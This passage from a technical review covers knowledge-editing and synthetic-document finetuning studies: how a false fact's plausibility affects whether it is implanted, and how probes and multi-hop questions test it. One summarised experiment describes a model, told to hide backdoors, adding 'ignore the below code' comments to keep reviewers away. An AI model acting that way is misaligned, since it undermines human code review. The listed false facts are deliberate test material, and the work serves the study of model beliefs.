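Fine-tuning and LoRA gave a different result. Ge and colleagues tested whether specific edits had lower ineffectiveness than abstract ones, and they report p-values between 0.96 and 0.99 for these two methods on the GPT-2 models. In a one-sided test like the one they describe, p-values this close to 1 mean that the abstract edits had lower ineffectiveness, although they conclude that the methods handle both levels similarly. The abstract falsehoods apparently started out less probable than the specific ones and ended up more probable. Something other than starting probability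 must have helped them, perhaps that "plant" and "animal" are common words whose probability fine-tuning can easily raise.

### What a before-and-after correlation measures

Perplexingness and ineffectiveness are the same quantity measured before and after editing, which makes their correlation hard to interpret. If an editing method did nothing, every target would keep its starting probability and the correlation would be 1. A correlation of 0.89 could therefore mean that implausible facts are harder to edit in, or that the method barely changed any of the facts.

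The correlation can also be high when every edit works. If a method raised every target's probability to between 95% and 99% and kept the targets in their original order, the correlation could be close to 1. The slope would be more informative, because it shows how much of the initial difference in log-probability remains after the edit.

Even a large remaining difference doesn't mean that the implausible fact moved less. Take two invented cases, with natural logarithms:

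| Target | Before | After | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 5% | 95% | 2.9 |
| Implausible | One in a million | 50% | 13.1 |

The implausible target ends up less probable, so its edit counts as less effective, even though its log-probability rose more than four times as much as the plausible target's. The final probability matters for getting the model to state the new fact, but determining whether the model is harder to shift toward an implausible target also requires measuring the gain.

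A second difficulty is that a word's probability depends on much more than the claim's plausibility. Rare words get low probabilities even when they are correct. Phrasing also affects the probability. "Pierre Curie's area of work is" can continue with "medicine" or "the study of medicine", and the more probability a model gives to "the", the less remains for "medicine" as the next word. Word rarity and phrasing affect the probabilities measured both before and after the edit, so they can produce a correlation unrelated to plausibility.

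GPT-J's results on HierarchyData suggest that this is a real concern. As the largest of the three models, GPT-J ought to be at least as good as the others at telling cats from plants. Yet it gave HierarchyData's false statements significantly higher probabilities than either GPT-2 model did. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-J is more receptive to new knowledge. But it may just be better at predicting that a category name will follow "is a kind of", whether or not the category is correct. One could partly correct for this by subtracting the log-probability that the model gives to the same word after the same phrase with other subjects.

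Ge and colleagues also did not question the edited models to check whether they used the new facts, judging that this would take too much labour. Their results therefore concern uptake on one prompt, in models released between 2019 and 2021 that are tiny by current standards. MEMIT's correlation fell from 0.64 in the smallest model to 0.08 in the largest, so these figures may not carry over to a model from 2026.

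### Overwriting a known fact or adding a new one

A new fact can have a low prior probability because the model has a confident answer that conflicts with it, or because the model has no answer at all. Rosati and colleagues separated these cases by checking whether the unedited model already gave the old fact. If it did, they counted the edit as an update. Otherwise, they counted it as an injection.

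One study tested longer texts instead of one-word answers. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model writes one article about the tower and another about the Champ de Mars, the park beside it. A smaller language model, trained to imitate survey ratings, then scores the articles from 1 to 7. The "edit consistency" score measures how far an article treats the new fact as true, and the "factual consistency" score measures how far it keeps the other facts correct.

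For false facts, updates had slightly lower edit consistency than injections, so overwriting a known fact was a little harder than adding one. Updates had better factual consistency, perhaps because a model that knows the old fact also knows more about the subject. For true facts, by contrast, edit consistency was higher when models already had a wrong answer than when they had none. Scores on the short-answer tests partly conflict with the finding for false facts, because MEND and IKE could score much higher on Llama-2-7b-chat when they replaced a known fact than when they added a new one.

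The samples are too small to settle the matter. Only 8 of the 100 CounterFact edits were updates for GPT-J, and 18 were for Llama-2-7b-chat. The zsRE edits provide more, with 35% to 58%. Most CounterFact edits therefore replace nothing that these models would have stated, although researchers describe them as replacing a fact.

The same experiments include a more direct comparison of true and false facts. For each of 100 zsRE questions, Rosati and colleagues made one edit that inserted the true answer and another that inserted a false one. In their example, Ovda Regio is a region of Venus, and the false version puts it on Titan, a moon of Saturn, which most people would find equally believable. The table shows edit consistency in the article about the subject, first for false facts and then for true ones:

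| Method | GPT-J | Llama-2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.6 / 1.9 | 3.7 / 5.7 |
| MEND | 3.6 / 5.0 | 3.0 / 5.0 |
| ROME | 2.4 / 3.3 | 5.3 / 5.4 |
| MEMIT | 1.9 / 2.6 | 4.8 / 5.9 |
| IKE | 2.1 / 2.5 | 5.4 / 6.5 |

True facts scored higher in all ten of these pairings and in all ten pairings with GPT-2 XL and the plain version of Llama 2. Their mean advantage over the twenty pairings is 0.8 points. This advantage is much more consistent than the paired benchmarks showed, and the subjects and relations are the same on both sides of each pairing.

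The better scores on true facts are probably due to contamination, because these facts are old and the models could have seen them in training. Before editing, Llama-2-7b-chat already gave 58% of the true facts and 24% of the false ones, while GPT-J gave 38% and 5%. The models may also have partly learned true facts that they failed to give. We can't correct for this by subtracting the starting scores, because the paper reports identical scores for the unedited models in both conditions. That looks like a mistake, since an article that puts Ovda Regio on Venus can't agree equally well with the true and false versions of that fact.

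### Surprising text spills over into other answers

A fact's low prior probability may also affect what an edit does to the rest of the model. ROME's formula does not determine whether implausible edits do more damage to similar facts. *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) studied this question for ordinary training on text.

Sun and colleagues had Google's Gemini model write 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The texts range from plain facts to fantastical stories to scrambled words. One says that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. They trained a model on one text at a time, mixed in with other training data for 20 to 40 steps, then tested it on unrelated prompts with the same theme. After training on the joy text, the model also described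 sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

They call this spill-over "priming" and measure it as the average factor by which the keyword's probability rises on the unrelated prompts:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{X_T}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid X_T)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid X_T)}\right]$$

Here $X_T$ is a prompt such as "The color of sand typically is".

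Sun and colleagues measured eight properties before training, including the model's overall loss on the text, and found that the best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability at the end of its text. Training caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was higher. The pattern held for models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families. Three exposures to a text, spaced 20 training steps apart, were enough to produce it. It was much weaker when the text was put in the prompt instead of being used for training.

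This is stronger evidence than the CounterFact correlations. The predictor and the outcome come from different prompts, so they aren't the same measurement taken twice. Each keyword also appears in 110 texts, and the relationship holds among texts that share a keyword, so it can't be due to some keywords being rarer than others.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the keyword's probability causes the priming. For each keyword, they took the four texts that had caused the most priming and had Gemini rewrite them so that a related word made the keyword much easier to predict. For example, the rewrite of a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion first called them a bright red-orange. Median priming fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text. Some drop was likely anyway because they had picked the most extreme cases, but plain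 paraphrases and texts about the claim's consequences reduced priming less.

The cause is unclear. A surprising keyword needs a larger change in probability, which might carry over to other prompts. In PaLM 2, priming grew in step with the model's learning of the text, but in Llama and Gemma it did not. Sun and colleagues also found that discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut PaLM 2's median priming by 96%, with little loss in how well the model learned the new text. A model can therefore learn something surprising without much spill-over. They did not test ROME or MEMIT, which choose their weight changes differently.

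In the rewriting experiment, first calling the banana red-orange made the word "vermilion" more predictable without making a vermilion banana more plausible. That change alone removed much of the spill-over. A correlation between edit success and a target's prior probability may likewise reflect how predictable the word is in its sentence as much as how plausible the claim is.

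## Experiments that implant facts of graded plausibility

When an edit consists of one sentence with one new word, it is hard to separate how predictable the word is from how plausible the claim is. Two related studies from 2025 reduced this problem by training models on thousands of documents about each claim, and by choosing claims that ranged from believable to absurd. In both studies, training implanted the plausible claims more firmly than the absurd ones, and the difference was clearest when the researchers gave the models a reason to doubt the claims. All the claims were false, so truth can't explain the difference.

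### Twelve false facts in three grades

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to implant twelve false facts, four in each of three grades:

| Grade | Example of a false fact | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training cutoff | President Trump announced a $5 billion AI research project called Gateway | He announced a $500 billion AI infrastructure project called Stargate |
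| Event before the cutoff | Saudi Arabia is one of twelve nations bidding to host the 2034 football World Cup | It was the only bidder |
| Egregiously false | The results of mathematical expressions depend on geographic location | They are the same everywhere |

Their main experiments trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, on 40,000 documents per fact. They count a model as believing a fact if it behaves consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts, and they measured this in four ways:

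- multiple-choice questions about details of the false story
- multiple-choice questions that offer both the true and the false version
- open questions, with a second language model judging which version the answer fits
- a comparison in which the model reads full descriptions of both versions and reasons about which is more likely

The comparison is the strictest test because it presents the model with both the true and false versions. Training moved the models towards the false facts in every grade on the other three measures, but in the comparison they chose the false version less often at each lower grade of plausibility.

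Different measures can give opposite results for the same implanted fact. After training on documents that describe an inverse cube law of gravity, Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem. But when it read descriptions of both the inverse cube and inverse square laws, it recognised that gravity follows the inverse square law.

Another implanted claim was that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". Haiku almost never accepted this claim in the comparison, but when a system prompt told it to hide backdoors in its code, it sometimes added such comments, apparently to keep reviewers away. A model can therefore act on an implausible fact that it rejects on reflection. However, stating the claim in the system prompt had the same effect, so this behaviour is weak evidence of belief.

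### Four grades and three methods

Slocum and colleagues extended this work to 24 false facts. They added a grade for subtle falsehoods and compared SDF with two other methods, usually implanting one fact at a time into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
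| Before the cutoff | Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of one event |
| Subtle | Children dream in black and white | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Each fact came with a story of several paragraphs, which can specify details that a triple alone omits, such as whether an inverse cube law of gravity changes the length of the year.

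For the prompting method, Slocum and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. To edit the model with AlphaEdit, they split the story into single-sentence edits. For SDF, they trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact.

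AlphaEdit did badly on almost everything, and adding more rewordings of each sentence didn't help. A claim such as "the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by a narrow margin" doesn't divide easily into a short subject and a short object, and without its context the model can't connect it with the rest of the story. AlphaEdit's failure therefore shows more about how the facts are structured than about how plausible they are.

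### Using a fact several steps away

Three tests measured whether the model used an implanted fact without a direct question about it. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, they were:

- **Downstream tasks:** write the code for a smart oven, or a web page with a recipe.
- **Causal implications:** describe the safety rules that a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment.
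- **Fermi estimates:** make a rough calculation of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers discarded answers that fitted neither clearly.

On the downstream tasks, both SDF and prompting led models to base their answers on the false fact at high rates, except when the fact was egregious. Both methods also changed the models' answers about causal implications and their Fermi estimates. Even an egregious fact could affect answers to distantly related questions. For example, training on the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

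The after-cutoff facts also scored high, but the unedited model already gave many answers that fit the false versions, so these scores reflect plausibility more than implanting. The before-cutoff and subtle facts are better evidence of implanting, because the model knew the truth before editing and still used the falsehood afterward, even several reasoning steps away.

Unlike MQuAKE's multi-hop questions, these Fermi estimates have no single right answer, so the judge has to assess the reasoning. In one implanted story, traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci numbers. The researchers asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. In the published examples, the SDF model cited the invented research as a source of demand and arrived at $66 million. The prompted model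 also mentioned the invented effect but reached only $23 million. The model edited with AlphaEdit ignored the effect and gave about the same figure as the prompted model.

An answer can thus count as using a fact just by mentioning it, even if the fact doesn't change the result. This matters for SDF in particular because its basic form made models bring up the implanted subject far more often than before, even in answers to distantly related questions. The ordinary web pages reduced this, and so did starting each document with a short tag that the model didn't learn to produce, but some of the excess remained. Part of SDF's score on Fermi estimates may therefore come from a tendency to mention the implanted subject. The smart oven is a cleaner test because its code has to contain some temperature.

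When Slocum and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of the story instead of 40,000 varied documents, it answered direct questions about as well but used the fact much less when answering indirect ones. Measuring edit success alone would have missed this difference.

### Scrutiny, critique and debate

A model may readily repeat an implanted claim but drop it at the first challenge, so Slocum and colleagues challenged the models in three ways. In one test, they used a system prompt to tell the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked the model to find the errors in a passage that assumed the implanted fact. In the third, a four-turn debate, Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out contradictions and argued for the truth.

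Prompted models often abandoned the false fact under this pressure, while SDF models mostly kept it. The warning about false training lowered the SDF models' scores only slightly, and in the debates they often defended the fact with details from the implanted story. When they criticised a passage, they usually missed the falsehood unless it was one of the least plausible.

Belief in the egregious facts was brittle. Llama, like Haiku, applied the inverse cube law to physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Neither prompting nor SDF scored high on egregious facts in the comparison of the two full stories. Stating the fact in the system prompt of an SDF model slightly increased belief in subtle and before-cutoff facts but significantly reduced belief in egregious ones, perhaps because it drew the model's attention to the claim and so made the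 model more likely to notice that it was false.

A model could also pass some of these tests without believing the false fact. To check this, Slocum and colleagues instructed an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on open and multiple-choice questions but poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. For subtle and before-cutoff facts, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model in scenarios where that answer would cause real harm.

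In an informal replication of Wang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, an instruction to pretend produced nearly perfect scores on all four measures, even when combined with a warning to think critically. The wording of the instructions evidently makes a large difference, and high scores on simple questions can't show that a model has stopped treating the claim as fiction. The harm scenarios are more convincing evidence, because pretending in them could cause harm.

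*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a compromise between prompting and SDF. The method trains a model on documents about many facts, each time with the relevant fact in a marked part of the system prompt, to get the model to adopt whatever fact appears there. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the resulting beliefs gave way more easily than those from ordinary SDF when challenged over several turns. This weakness could come from keeping the fact in the prompt or from training less on each fact, since the new method used 200 to 500 documents per fact, while each of the 25 ordinary SDF models had 10,000 on its single fact.

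### More time to think

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether longer reasoning would expose the implanted facts. They used Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, and implanted two egregious facts, two subtle ones and two from before the cutoff. They lengthened the model's reasoning in four ways: asking for up to 30 steps, asking for increasingly rigorous analysis, telling it to think for between five seconds and a full working day, and forcing it to use an exact number of tokens. In every case they also told the model to question its knowledge and look for contradictions.

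None of this consistently reduced belief in the implanted facts, in any of the three grades. In one example, Qwen's reasoning mentioned that 350 °F is common advice for baking cakes, but its conclusion was still 450 °F. The reasoning switched between the true and false versions partway through in at most about 10% of cases. These switches were typically from false to true on egregious facts and from true to false on more plausible ones. When longer reasoning had an effect, it seems to have favoured whichever version was more plausible to the trained model.

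The experiment stopped at 1,200 tokens, a short limit for a reasoning model, because Qwen began to repeat itself beyond that. Slocum and colleagues also point out that current training may give models little practice in questioning firmly held facts. A model trained to check its own premises might do better, especially with access to a search engine.

Across the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models adopted six test facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested only egregious facts in three Claude models of increasing capability. Better knowledge of physics might help larger models reject a false law of gravity, but they may also learn more from each document.

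### Looking for belief in the activations

Behaviour can mislead, so both teams also examined the models' internal activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation vector $a$ from one layer, while the model reads a statement, and calculates

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^T a + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means "true". Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on statements they know to be true or false, then apply the probe to new ones. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version, in which $w$ is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

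#### The standard test

For their first test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 general-knowledge questions, using activations from layer 35 of the edited Llama model. They then ran the probe on pairs of statements about each implanted fact, one true and one false. An implant passed only if the probe labelled the false statement true and the true one false.

Facts implanted by SDF passed the standard probe at a high rate in most plausibility grades, but the most egregious facts did not. Facts supplied by prompting passed about as often, even though prompted models abandoned them under pressure. The probe may therefore detect what the model treats as true in the current context, which is weaker than settled belief.

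#### The adversarial test

The second test was harder to pass because the probe could also learn from implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts in the test that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. To succeed, the probe had to find one direction in the activations that separates false implants from both genuine knowledge and true implants.

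This probe identified most of the false facts. It missed only some of the most plausible ones implanted by SDF: all the after-cutoff facts and three of the five before-cutoff facts. No linear probe of this kind could distinguish these from things the model had really learned.

The after-cutoff result is unsurprising, since the model had no knowledge of the truth for a probe to find. The before-cutoff facts are more informative because the original training text contradicted them. The sample is small, but three of the five passed, which shows that SDF can overwrite a reported event without leaving a trace that such a probe detects.

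The probe may flag a false fact because it detects traces of the training process, even if the model believes the fact. To examine this, Slocum and colleagues trained another probe without the true implants, so that it could use anything that marks a fact as synthetic. This probe caught more of the before-cutoff facts, but all the after-cutoff facts and some of the before-cutoff ones still passed.

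They also broke the adversarial probe down into simpler features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding interpretable patterns in activations. Besides ordinary truth features, they found features for hypothetical scenarios, which counted against a statement, and for "normalness", which counted in its favour. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Such words are more natural in a document about a new law of gravity than in one about a golfer's career decision. The probe may therefore detect implausible facts partly by the tone of the documents about them.

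### How much text a fact needs

The amount of training text needed to implant a fact is another measure of resistance. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models usually began to agree with the false facts between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, the subtle and before-cutoff facts scored high on direct and multiple-choice questions. Scores for the egregious facts kept rising up to 40,000 documents.

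Implanting absurd facts also required more varied text. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps constant but cut the different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, so the model trained on each one 20 times. Belief in the more plausible facts hardly fell, but agreement on open questions dropped from 80% to 50% for a claim about "ignore" comments in code, apparently the one from Wang and colleagues' backdoor experiment.

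One explanation is that a plausible fact conflicts with little of the model's other knowledge, so the model can learn it from a few sources repeated many times. An absurd fact conflicts with knowledge that the model uses in many settings, and 2,000 documents may not cover enough of those settings. The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment didn't measure which settings each set of documents covered.

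Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and found that the apparent reliability of the sources made almost no difference. Consistency and directness mattered more. Documents worked less well when they contradicted the story or referred to the claim only vaguely, whether or not they looked realistic.

### Documents that announce their own falsehood

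If truth itself affects what a model learns, labeling a document as false should weaken the implant. Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a notice saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also identified the false parts.

The notices reduced belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When the researchers showed the model a document with such a notice and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily identified it as false. During training, however, it either didn't use this ability or learned the content anyway.

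Only one change prevented implanting across all grades of plausibility. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which the system prompt described the facts as false and instructed the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model gave true answers again. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction prevented implanting less completely at the top of a document than in a conversation.

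Explicitly labeling a plausible claim as false had much less effect than the content of the claim itself. Absurd claims seem easier to reject, and for those the label was decisive.

### Predicting success from the model's own probabilities

The four grades are based on human judgement, so Slocum and colleagues also tried two measures of plausibility from the unedited model. For the first, they asked the model to rate each claim from 1 (completely impossible) to 10 (true). For the second, they gave the model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, and took the average log-probability it assigned to the false one.

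They fitted an S-shaped curve to predict, from each measure, how strongly the model would accept the 24 facts after SDF. The rating predicted this only weakly. The log-probability predicted it much better, accounting for about 60% of the variation between facts for most outcomes ($r^2$ close to 0.6).

That is ten times the median of 6% that Ge and colleagues found for CounterFact edits. Part of the reason may be that the 24 facts cover a much wider range of plausibility, from events the model already expected to a false law of physics. The measure is also better because the researchers normalised the probabilities over the two options, so an unusual word or awkward phrase should distort it less than it distorts the probability of a single next word.

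The estimate is still rough: for an ordinary correlation with 24 cases, an $r^2$ of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.8. More seriously, the curve predicts the final level of belief, not how much it changed. The after-cutoff facts started high and finished high, which strengthens the relationship even if SDF contributed little. One of the outcomes also uses the same multiple-choice questions as the predictor, so it shares the before-and-after problem of the CounterFact study. Outcomes such as Fermi estimates avoid this second problem because they use different questions. Repeating the analysis without the after-cutoff facts, and with the unedited model's score subtracted from each outcome, would show how much of the relationship remains.

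### What graded falsehoods can show about truth

Unlike the benchmark pairs, Slocum and colleagues' set contains only false facts. One model receives them all by the same procedure, and the tests follow the same pattern and use the same judge for every grade of plausibility. Differences between the grades therefore can't come from some facts being true and others false, so they are better evidence for an effect of plausibility than any comparison of MQuAKE's two halves.

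The design can't measure what truth adds by itself, because it has no matching set of true facts. The adversarial probe comes closest to measuring this. Its training data included 20 true implants, yet it still couldn't separate the most plausible false implants from genuine knowledge. Wang and colleagues provide a further hint, since their synthetic documents implanted true events from after the cutoff about as well as real documents did, and sometimes better.

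Several weaknesses limit what the grades can show:

- **The grading is partly circular.** Slocum and colleagues sorted the facts using rules of thumb that roughly track how hard a fact is to implant. Some relationship between grade and success was therefore built in. The analysis of log-probabilities avoids this.
- **The grades contain different kinds of fact.** The two most plausible grades consist of news events, while the examples in the other two are mostly general claims about how the world works. A law of gravity has far more consequences than a golfer's decision, and so offers a critic far more contradictions to find.
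- **Some placements are doubtful.** Wang and colleagues put the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024 in the same grade as mathematics that changes with location. The first is false but quite easy to believe.
- **Refusals distort the after-cutoff scores.** Asked open questions about those events, the unedited model declined to answer about half the time and the trained model about a fifth of the time. The scores cover only the answers that remained.

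Discarding answers that the judge finds unclear could also hide differences between grades. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 30 fit the false fact, 10 fit the truth and 60 are too vague to call. Without the vague answers, the score is 75%, although the model clearly relied on the false fact in only 30 of the 100. If models hedge more about absurd facts, discarding vague answers would make those facts look better implanted than they are. Publishing the share of discarded answers for each grade would show whether they do.

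The three-way comparison of a real change with a plausible and an implausible alternative would also work with SDF, as long as each version had the same number of documents, written in the same neutral tone.

### Where later studies disagree

A small follow-up study on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters seems to contradict the finding that a low prior makes a fact harder to implant. The study trained the models on the documents for three of Wang and colleagues' egregious facts and measured their beliefs with a truth probe. Most of the test statements were consequences of each fact or the opposites of those consequences, such as the claim that schools had updated their science curricula after the discovery of the dwarf planet. Probabilities that started close to 0 or 1 changed more than those that started in the middle. Among statements that the implanted fact should have made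 more likely, the rank correlation between starting probability and change averaged −0.67.

This is compatible with the earlier result, because it concerns change, whereas Slocum and colleagues predicted the final level. The probe is also an uncertain measure of plausibility in models this small. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model's probe gave location-dependent mathematics a probability of 40%. After training, the probe separated ordinary true and false statements less sharply, which alone would pull extreme values towards the middle. But unrelated control statements showed no such trend, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

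The same follow-up found that the implanted facts affected related beliefs less in the larger of its two models. For the cake and dwarf planet facts, belief in the claim itself rose, but belief in its consequences barely changed. Slocum and colleagues, however, found wide effects in a model nearly ten times larger. The difference in model size may explain this, but the studies also used different measures. The follow-up applied a probe to single statements, while Slocum and colleagues judged long answers in which the model could bring up the fact itself.

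*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also reports limited spread. SDF with documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not their answers to more distant questions or their behaviour in downstream tasks. In the same paper, training on conversations that express liberal or conservative opinions did affect a downstream task, a test of gender bias.

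The choice of tasks could account for much of the disagreement. Slocum and colleagues selected tasks for which the implanted fact was relevant, such as programming an oven to bake a cake, which requires choosing a temperature. But a model can complete many tasks without taking a position on the gig economy. The content also differs, since documents about a contested social issue convey an attitude along with their facts, and a model can learn the facts without changing its own attitude.

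Plausibility probably does not explain this gap. Claims about overdiagnosis or conditions in factory farming are presumably much easier for a model to accept than an inverse cube law of gravity, yet the law affected even estimates about distant planets. A fact that a model accepts easily may still have little effect on its behavior if few of its tasks depend on that fact.

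## Why edited facts fail in multi-step reasoning, and what supporting context changes

Even when a model can recall an edited fact, it often fails on questions that depend on it. Experiments support three explanations: the edit may be in layers that the model doesn't use for the reasoning step that needs the fact, the old fact may remain alongside the new one, or the model's written reasoning may omit or reject the new fact. Implausible edits could make each problem worse, but researchers have directly compared plausible and implausible edits only for the third. Other studies keep the false fact the same but add a story or a cause that supports it.

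### Edits in layers that the second step does not use

ROME and similar methods write a new fact into a fairly early layer, where the model retrieves it when it reads the subject's name. A multi-hop question may not contain that name. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso was a citizen.

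To find out why, they measured which words GPT-J favoured in each layer at the last token of two-hop questions. The intermediate subject (here, Spain) was most prominent in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the intermediate subject in one layer at a time lowered the probability of the final answer mainly in layers 17 to 19, while suppressing an unrelated word had no clear effect. The model apparently identifies "Spain" first and then looks up the capital in later layers, which still supply "Madrid".

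If so, an edit should work when the edited fact is the first step of the question and fail when it is the second. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PMET, a locate-and-edit method related to MEMIT. The edited model answered 64.3% of questions correctly when the edited fact came first and 2.9% when it came second. The unedited model scored 50.6% and 41.7% on the two groups, presumably measured against the original answers, so the second group wasn't much harder before the edit.

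In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ROME to edit GPT-J at different layers. They used 240 questions in which the edited fact came first and 359 in which it came second, with prompts that encouraged the model to answer without writing out any steps. "Recall" below is the share of reworded direct questions that the model answered with the new fact.

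| Edited layer | Edited fact first: recall | Edited fact first: two-hop accuracy | Edited fact second: recall | Edited fact second: two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

When the edited fact was the second step of a two-hop question, editing deeper layers led to more correct answers, even though the model recalled the fact itself far less often. For every 100 facts recalled, it answered about 5 two-hop questions correctly after edits in layer 5 and about 36 after edits in layer 20. When the edited fact was the first step, this number fell from about 31 to 10.

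Recall gets worse in deep layers because ROME finds the fact by its key, the vector for the subject's name, and in deep layers that vector depends more on the surrounding wording. The similarity between the keys for an original prompt and a reworded one, where 1 means they point in the same direction, fell from about 0.80 in layer 5 to 0.50 in layer 25.

Copying the edit into six layers raised average two-hop accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%. The whole gain came from questions where the edited fact is the second hop. The new object is the answer to those questions, so a model that repeats it too readily will score well. The edited model probably did this to some extent, because the share of neighbouring facts left intact on CounterFact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%.

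Under this explanation, plausibility should matter little, because a fact stored in layer 5 can't affect a lookup in layer 20, however believable it is. Results with realistic updates are consistent with this. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) introduces FictBio, a dataset built from part of MQuAKE-T. FictBio contains realistic changes, such as new heads of government and company headquarters, but replaces the real people with invented ones, so that "Eleanor Sterling" becomes British prime minister. These edits are plausible but false, and no model can have learned the invented people's appointments in training.

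With Qwen3-32B answering directly, locate-and-edit methods did worse on these plausible edits than on MQuAKE's counterfactual ones:

| Method | FictBio: multi-hop accuracy | MQuAKE counterfactual: multi-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 3.0% | 11.7% |
| MEMIT | 3.6% | 12.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 4.3% | 17.6% |

FictBio uses MQuAKE-T's test questions. Many of these probably ask who leads the country that a person or thing comes from, which puts the edited fact last in the reasoning chain. That position would also explain why ROME and MEMIT did badly on real changes in the 2023 tests without written steps. Once GPT-J wrote out its reasoning, the country's name appeared in the text and the early layers could retrieve the edit, which would explain why scores improved with chain of thought. This explanation is untested.

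Plausibility could still help when the edited fact comes first in the chain, because the next step needs a fact about the new object. The model is likely to know whom a senior politician married but may know little about a randomly chosen person. This is conjecture, and MQuAKE removes much of the possible advantage for GPT-J by keeping only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J can recall.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose IFMET, which makes each edit twice. It edits early layers with an ordinary prompt, then later layers with a two-hop prompt such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". With chain of thought, GPT-J's accuracy on the 3,000 counterfactual questions was 31.0% after editing with IFMET, compared with 17.0% with PMET.

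In a smaller test, IFMET scored 28.4% and PMET 15.9%. Editing the later layers with the ordinary prompt gave 17.7%, and using the two-hop prompt in early layers gave 15.1%, so IFMET needed both changes. However, the two-hop prompts have the same form as the test questions, and the researchers built them from MQuAKE's own facts, so some of the gain may come from editing with similar questions.

### The old fact survives the edit

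ROME makes the new answer more probable, but it doesn't remove the old one. In He and colleagues' experiments, the old answer was still among the model's ten most probable next tokens in 46% of cases.

A separate team with another Zhang as lead author tested whether these remnants affect multi-hop answers. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, measured what remains of an old fact by a "retain score":

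$$RS = \frac{D_o - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$D_o$ is the raw score the edited model gives to the old object, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores for all possible next tokens. After ROME edits, GPT-J gave the old multi-hop answer more often and the new one less often on questions with higher retain scores.

In this correlation, the score for a question with several edits is the sum of the scores of all its old facts, so questions with more edits tend to have higher totals. Those questions are also harder for ROME, which could account for part of the fall in correct answers.

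Removing the old fact is a better test of cause. The team's method, KELE, adds a penalty to ROME's search for a new value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} = \max(0,\; D_o - D_k)$$

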